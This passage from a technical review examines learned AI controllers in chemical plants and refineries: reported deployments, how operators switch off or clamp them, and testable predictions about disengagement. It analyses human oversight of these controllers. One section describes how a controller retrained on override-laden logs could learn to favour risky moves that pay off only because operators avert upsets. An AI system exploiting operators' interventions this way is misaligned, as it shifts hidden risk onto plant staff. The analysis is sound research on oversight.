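Direct control began on January 17, 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran for 840 hours (35 days), and Sakura says operators never took over manually and the plant made no off-specification product. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

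The operators were less comfortable than this record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They left it on, so an override count would be zero. The same person says the operators are now happy to let it run the valves.

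A revised version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. After a field test of almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would officially adopt the system. According to Sakura, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. The column had no working MPC for comparison, so these results don't show that the system would beat a well-designed one. The controller holds the level within about 5% of its target, and staff hope to reduce that to 2%.

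By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. It works within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and safety systems remain active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. This account comes from the plant owner, but Sakura gave it at Yokogawa's customer conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article.

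### Two units at the Kawasaki refinery

ENEOS Corporation, the oil company in the same group, has a separate project with the AI developer Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. One of the two units there also makes butadiene, so the projects are easy to confuse. The first trial lasted two days. The software monitored 25 key variables and adjusted 12 valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021).

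The companies say the software learns from past and simulated data to predict future sensor readings and the valve changes the unit will need. They don't call this reinforcement learning. In one example, the software predicted that a product property would exceed its upper limit if nothing changed, and acted to prevent that.

Continuous operation began in January 2023. ENEOS (2023) described 13 key variables and nine valves, fewer than in the trial, without explaining the change. The company may have reduced the controller's authority or counted differently. In a progress report to a government safety council, ENEOS (2024) said the AI was in constant use on the butadiene unit. ENEOS also asked the government to consider long-term subsidies, because it expected AI for running plants to take a long time to develop.

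The second unit is much larger. It distils crude oil, and changes in the type of crude regularly disturb it. ENEOS (2024) announced that AI had been running it continuously since January 2024, reading 930 sensors and adjusting 13 valves to control 24 key variables. The company says both units run more efficiently than under manual control but gives no figures. A later summary, ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes both as in regular operation and doesn't mention a third.

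### Learned models in refinery optimizers

Other suppliers keep the usual structure of APC and replace its model. Linares and Spinner describe such a controller from their company, oPRO.ai, in *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*. It runs four columns that separate light hydrocarbons, with 10 MVs and 25 CVs. Every minute, a neural network predicts how the columns will respond, and an optimizer looks for the best moves within limits that operators set. An operator could therefore clamp this controller just like an MPC.

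A neural network can represent a gain that changes with operating conditions. In a simulated reactor that Linares and Spinner describe, one gain varied more than tenfold, whereas in the earlier furnace example the temperature began to cycle when the gain only doubled. Because operators can't see how the network works, the company draws a set of response curves for each pair of variables, and engineers check the direction and size of each response before the controller goes live.

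One such controller had run in closed loop for more than two years, and throughput rose by 4%. A second, on a parallel unit, took just over three months from the start of the project to commissioning. Both figures come from the supplier, which doesn't name the refinery.

oPRO.ai also reports an optimizer for three units that remove sulfur from naphtha, with estimated benefits of more than $4 million a year. It sends new targets to the existing APC every five minutes, so it can do little if operators have switched that APC off. Imubit, the supplier of Big West's controller, sells similar systems. Kellie Hickey, its engineer, writes in PTQ that they can update a plant's targets as market conditions change, or combine APC and economic optimization in one application.

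### Advisers and AI agents in the control room

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, still uses its AI only to advise operators, who decide what to do. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained fast models on the results. These models recommend how to run the plant, including for 1-butene production. Evonik reported in November 2026 that the first applications, at Marl and Antwerp, had cut steam use per unit of product by about 6%.

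The company thinks savings of 9 to 18% are possible in the long term, but it doesn't say how often operators follow the advice. If they followed half of it and each accepted recommendation saved 12%, the average saving would be the same 6%. The company would then gain more by finding out why operators reject the other half than by improving the models.

Suppliers are also introducing AI agents, programs that can work through a problem in several steps. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The agents are meant to detect abnormal situations early, make recommendations and take some decisions for the operator. In its announcement, Honeywell cites potential gains in efficiency and reliability but gives no measured results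 and doesn't specify which equipment the agents could control.

In September 2026 another company, ControlRooms, launched agents that look for unusual patterns across thousands of measurements and help staff find their causes, as reported in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Neither announcement shows a language model controlling a real plant. The experiments described earlier, in which language models responded to upsets, all used simulations.

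### What companies publish about switching off

| Deployment | Who reports it | Longest reported use | What is published on interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | owner and developer | nine months of results, by 2018 | operators can exit, no count |
| Two buildings with Trane controls | developers and supplier | three months each, on alternate days | reasons for disabling, no count |
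| Yokkaichi column | owner and supplier | more than four years | no takeover in the first 35 days, no count since |
| Kawasaki butadiene unit | owner and developer | since January 2023 | nothing beyond "constant use" |
| Kawasaki crude unit | owner and developer | since January 2024 | nothing beyond "regular operation" |
| Columns with oPRO.ai's controller | supplier | more than two years | nothing |
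| Evonik Oxeno's advisory system | owner | not stated | no acceptance rate |
| Borouge agents | supplier | proof of concept, length not stated | nothing |

The Yokkaichi trial comes closest to a published service factor, at 100% of 840 hours. That is impressive for a new controller, but staff were watching it closely and knew it was a test. Four years of routine use is much better evidence that operators accept it. However, a controller that was off for 7,000 of the about 35,000 hours in four years, a service factor of 80%, could also be described as in routine use. The terms "continuous" and "constant" use at Kawasaki are similarly imprecise.

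There is even less information on clamping. Google and the researchers who worked with Trane say that some of their limits were narrow, but none of these companies reports whether operators later tightened the limits on a controller in routine use. Effective utilization can't be calculated for any of their controllers. The only specific account of operators wanting to stop a learned controller is of the phone calls at Yokkaichi, which the plant's staff mentioned in an interview for the supplier's website.

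## What the switch-off record predicts for learned controllers

The operators at Yokkaichi wanted to stop the AI because it used the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Operators often switch off MPC for the same reason. Companies publish little about interruptions to learned controllers, so the MPC record is the best guide to what will happen to them. The comparison depends on the learned controller's design. It can be a learned model with an optimizer, as in the Trane buildings, or a fixed policy, which acts directly and changes only when engineers retrain it.

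The forecasts below are inferences from how the two designs work. Nobody has counted these causes for learned controllers.

| Cause of disengagement in MPC | Learned model with an optimizer | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct moves look wrong | about the same | grows, with no list of active limits to show |
| The plant drifts away from the model | weakens if the training data cover the change | carries over until someone retrains it |
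| Sensors fail | carries over | carries over |
| Prices or goals change | carries over, but engineers can edit them | grows, unless prices are among the inputs |
| Operators clamp the limits | carries over | grows, because the policy can't re-plan |
| The engineer leaves | carries over | carries over |
| The controller saves operators little work | weakens where it replaces a tedious manual job | weakens in the same way |

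### Less to inspect and more to relearn

An engineer who wants to know why an MPC raised the reflux can look up the gains and the active constraints. A fixed learned policy doesn't list these. Software can calculate how strongly each measurement affects the policy's output, but it cannot identify which limit the move was meant to respect, because the network may not represent that limit separately. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that physical prediction models help people understand a plant, and that a neural network used in their place still predicts the plant's behavior but may not help people understand it.

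Operators may lose less than engineers do, because many never used the gain matrix. But they still need to be able to phone someone who can explain a strange move by the controller. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that when nobody can explain what a system is doing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off".

In the same article, Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, gives an example of how understanding a controller helps an operator. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one operator knew that the APC would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. The operator adjusted the controller to hold the feed steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator, faced with a feed cut, could say only that the APC had done it. With a fixed policy, even the first operator might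 have been unable to predict the controller's response or adjust it.

Retraining can also make what operators have learned about a policy out of date. After months of watching it correct reel moisture with one handle, they may find that the new version uses another. An MPC update can do this too, but an engineer can compare the old and new gains line by line. To compare two versions of a policy, engineers would have to run a few thousand logged situations through both, then show operators the largest differences before the changeover.

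### Drift, sensors and staff

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies the changes that can upset a trained policy and tests them in a small grid world. Several have counterparts in a plant, where fouling changes the dynamics, new prices change the reward, and a drifting analyzer changes the observations. Reiter and colleagues rate MPC as inherently adaptable but say reinforcement learning needs retraining and generalizes poorly outside its training conditions. They call their comparison simplified and allow for exceptions.

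Learned controllers often read many more sensors than an MPC does. The one on the Kawasaki crude unit reads 930. If each sensor were faulty 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be faulty 61% of the time. Engineers can train a network to tolerate missing or wrong inputs, but they have to anticipate the need.

A Finnish cardboard factory has already had this kind of trouble with an AI system that recommends chemical doses for its wastewater. Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, interviewed the plant's two operators, who treated the recommendations as one source of information and did not let them guide their actions. Dirty instruments and the delay before a dose took effect had made some of the system's information inaccurate. The system also did not account for planned process changes, and wrong network addresses, for instance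 after a software update, distorted its values.

Staffing is unlikely to matter less for learned controllers than for conventional ones. In PTQ, Kellie Hickey of Imubit called for a dedicated owner on site, including for the learned controllers that her company sells. A supplier has an incentive to say the opposite, so this is fairly good evidence.

### What happens when an operator clamps a policy

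An MPC solves its optimization again at every cycle, so when an operator narrows a limit, the next plan takes account of it. A learned model with an optimizer does the same. A fixed policy has no optimization to repeat. Unless the limits are among its inputs, its output stays the same and the control system clips it to the nearest permitted value:

$$\operatorname{clip}(u)=\min\left(\max(u,\,u_{\min}),\,u_{\max}\right)$$

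*MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023) applies this rule during training. This does no harm while the limits stay the same, because the policy learns with them in place, but it causes trouble when somebody changes the limits afterwards.

In the earlier dryer example, extra steam in section 4 ($u_1$) dries the paper at both the size press and the reel, while extra steam in section 5 ($u_2$) dries it only at the reel. Suppose engineers trained a policy with an upper limit of 1 on $u_2$. For paper that is 2 units too wet at both points, the best settings are $u_1=2$ and $u_2=1$, which remove both errors. Then a steam valve starts to leak, and an operator lowers the limit on $u_2$ to 0.5.

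| Controller | Output ($u_1$, $u_2$) | Plant receives | Size press error | Reel error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.2, 0.5 | 2.2, 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Fixed policy, clipped | 2, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The clipped policy gives exactly the same result as two single loops, so the plant has lost the coordination it paid for. The difference from the MPC is small here, but if an error at the reel matters ten times as much as one at the size press, the weighted penalty is 2.5 for the clipped policy and 0.71 for the MPC.

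The policy is now also in a situation that did not occur in training. The size press is on target but the reel stays 0.5 too wet, an error that more steam in section 5 always corrected in training. Its output may remain set for more steam than the plant can deliver. If the network has a memory of recent measurements, the persistent error could also push $u_1$ up or down, and its training doesn't determine which.

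Engineers can avoid this by including the limit among the inputs and varying it in training. The network could then learn that the best $u_1$ is $(6-u_{2,\max})/2.5$ for limits between 0 and 1. But if they train it only on limits between 1 and 1.5, the best $u_1$ is always 2, and a network that continues this pattern will still choose 2 when the limit falls to 0.5, where the best value is 2.2. A real controller also has many more limits. Ten handles have 20 high and low limits, and three possible values for each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

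Research on simulated robots suggests that the approach works within the range of the training data. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, called adapting to new limits without retraining "largely unexplored" and proposed a method for it. The policy in *SaFormer* (2023) met 11 of 12 limits drawn from the range of its data. It failed on the tightest limit in the smallest dataset, which had 202 runs, while the others had more than 1,000. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a simpler policy that took the limit as an input did reasonably well inside its data's range, but outside that range it either incurred much higher safety costs or performed its task much worse. All three papers concern limits on the total safety cost of a run, so they are only an analogy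 for clamping a valve.

The training method can make a large difference. *From Noise to Control* (2026) tested nine ways of teaching a simulated robot to close a drawer, then blocked all but one of the strategies it had learned. With two of the methods, the robot still closed the drawer every time, and with two others it never did.

Another remedy is to correct the policy's output before it reaches the plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) does this by searching nearby for a better action, using a learned cost model designed to make the search easy. On the dryer, such a search could find $u_1=2.2$ if the cost model were accurate, but adding it would make the controller partly an optimizer again.

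### Overrides as training data

When engineers retrain a controller on plant records, those records include the effects of operators' interventions. Suppose a certain increase in feed earns $2,000 but, if nobody intervenes, causes a $50,000 upset one time in ten. Without intervention, it loses $3,000 on average. If operators catch 80% of these upsets in time, the log shows an average gain of about $1,000. A controller that learns from this log will make the move more often, although the move is profitable only because operators prevent most of the upsets.

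Deleting the periods of manual control from the training data would make this worse, because it would remove the failures that operators caught. A controller trained to copy the operators' actions would learn their good corrections but also their habits, such as a safety margin that nobody can justify any more.

Clamps also remove information. While the limit on $u_2$ is 0.5, outputs of 0.6, 1 and 3 all have the same effect on the dryer, so the data can't show which was best. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated electricity markets, where clipping maps a whole region of a policy's outputs to one point.

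It is also hard to use old records to check whether a retrained policy is better. The basic method, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}{p_{\text{old}}(u_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}$$

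$G_i$ is the total cost or reward of run $i$, and $w_i$ is the run's weight. For each interval $t$, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action $u$ in state $x$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is that probability for the controller that produced the log. Most industrial controllers always respond to the same state in the same way. If the new policy would have acted differently even once in a run, that run gets zero weight. Suppose both controllers always respond to the same state in the same way, and they agree in 95% of intervals, independently. They would then agree throughout only 0.6% of 100-interval runs, and the rest would get zero weight. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed since the log was recorded.

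A better log would record the action the controller proposed, the action the plant received, who changed it and why. The Finnish advisory system prompts operators for a reason when they reject its advice, but operators told Koskinen and colleagues that they weren't sure who read the reasons or how often.

### Why learned controllers might do better

This forecast may well be too pessimistic. Much of the trouble with MPC comes from linear models that stop fitting the plant, and a network can learn gains that change with conditions. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess policy trained on an approximate model and then adapted to the true process. It outperformed nonlinear MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and model error. They also describe a learned controller installed on open photobioreactors to control their acidity. It learned from a PID controller's records, and daily retraining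 then helped it track its target more closely with less control effort.

Learned controllers might also need less upkeep. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) lists as a key advantage that a model-free policy needs no accurate model once it is running. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) adds that such policies need little computation online and can use existing knowledge of the process. AI may also relieve the shortage of engineers. Jonathan Alexander, who manages AI and analytics at the chemical company Albemarle, told Chemical Processing that coding tools now let engineers write in minutes what used to take days. If finding and fixing a faulty model becomes that much faster, plants will have less reason to put it off.

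A learned controller can also be interpretable. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps the operating recipes and simple controllers that many plants already use, and uses reinforcement learning to tune only their parameters. This needs much less data, and an operator can still read the recipe.

A plant can have the controller only recommend actions until operators are ready to let it act on its own, as ENEOS Materials did for six months. Operators there may have accepted the controller more because it took over a tedious manual job than because of its learning algorithm.

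Some of the promises made for learned controllers were made earlier for adaptive and nonlinear control, which were supposed to handle changing or nonlinear plants. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of an international committee on industrial control. Among the 34 members with a background in process control, 59% said MPC had a high impact. Only 9% said the same of adaptive control and 9% of nonlinear control, and at least half rated each of these two methods as having little or no impact. Today's networks are far more capable, so the survey is weak evidence about whether they will work, but it does suggest that a better algorithm isn't enough to get a controller used.

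### Explanations tested with and without operators

Most research on explaining learned controllers leaves operators out. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run industrial air compressors. In a simulation-based evaluation, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They tested it on invented situations and used SHAP, a method that divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it. The pressure and the demand forecast influenced its decisions most, which makes physical sense. An engineer could use such checks before commissioning, but they don't show whether an operator would understand a particular move while running the plant.

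*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask questions in ordinary language about a policy that controls the levels in four connected water tanks. Language models choose an explanation tool, run it and describe the result. With GPT-4.1 and a few examples to follow, the software chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. It can also simulate alternatives. When a user asked why the policy didn't do the opposite, the simulation showed that the opposite action would help one tank at first but make another worse. Operators need this kind of answer, but it depends on an accurate simulator, and no operators took part in the study.

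AspenTech, which sells APC software, takes a similar approach with its AI adviser. Its chief AI technologist told Chemical Processing that an unaided language model asked to explain a controller would make something up, so the adviser runs simulations and ranks the options. Dow's specialists tried the adviser on live controllers and felt they learned little more from it than from their existing screens. Dow hasn't yet given it to operators, who might gain more from it.

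Explanations of model outputs have confused operators in tests. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed a forecasting model to eight control room operators at a copper plant and six at a pulp mill. Most didn't understand the display of important inputs at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly assumed that an important input had caused the forecast to change, and a few thought the model could adjust the process itself. A SHAP chart for a controller could easily cause the same confusion.

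Good advice can help people act faster, but they may follow the plant less closely. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested 48 volunteers, mostly students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Half got advice from software in which a readable model of causes and effects proposed a range and a learned policy picked a value within it. The average time to the first step, such as switching a faulty valve to manual, was 107 seconds with advice and 276 without it in one scenario, and 63 and 267 seconds in another. A third scenario showed no significant difference. The group with advice did worse on questions about the plant during the scenarios, although both groups rated their own awareness about equally.

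Trust can still grow with use. The two Finnish operators said theirs had improved, perhaps because the developers fixed faults or because the operators learned when to ignore the adviser.

### Predictions that could fail

If learned controllers follow the same pattern as MPC, their effective utilization will fall after the project team leaves, even where the service factor stays high. To test this, a company would need to record both figures monthly, measured against the original limits, from commissioning until at least two years after the team leaves. If effective utilization fell by less than five percentage points across a few dozen controllers, that would count against the prediction.

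Learned controllers with high service factors are also likely to be clamped often, which the service factor does not show. Clamping is easy to measure for a fixed policy, because the control system can log the output before and after clipping. The prediction is wrong if operators rarely tighten limits in routine use and the two values are nearly always the same. A related test is to apply the same clamp to an MPC and a fixed policy on the same simulated unit. The policy's performance should drop more than the MPC's, unless its training covered that limit.

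Operators will probably switch off learned controllers more often when the controllers have larger action sets. If each manipulated variable has a fault 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a controller with 10 variables will have at least one fault 5% of the time, and a controller with 40 will have at least one 18% of the time. Dropping a variable from a large MPC can cause the surprising moves that Forbes and colleagues describe. A fixed learned policy may not let operators drop a variable, so they would have to switch off the whole controller. Large units are harder to run, which could also lead operators to switch off the controller, so a fair test would alternate monthly between a small and a large action set on the same unit. The prediction is wrong if the controller is off for as many hours with the small set as with the large one.

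Switch-offs should rise in the weeks after retraining, even when the new version performs better. A company could test this by choosing release dates at random and comparing the mode logs before and after each release. If switch-offs don't rise over 20 or 30 releases, operators are adjusting more easily than the MPC record suggests.

Learned controllers that take over tedious manual work should stay on more than those that replace an APC application operators already liked. Testing this would require service factors and override reasons from both groups, including abandoned controllers. If the first group is off just as often as the second, the success at Yokkaichi probably came more from the six months of preparation than from the choice of column.
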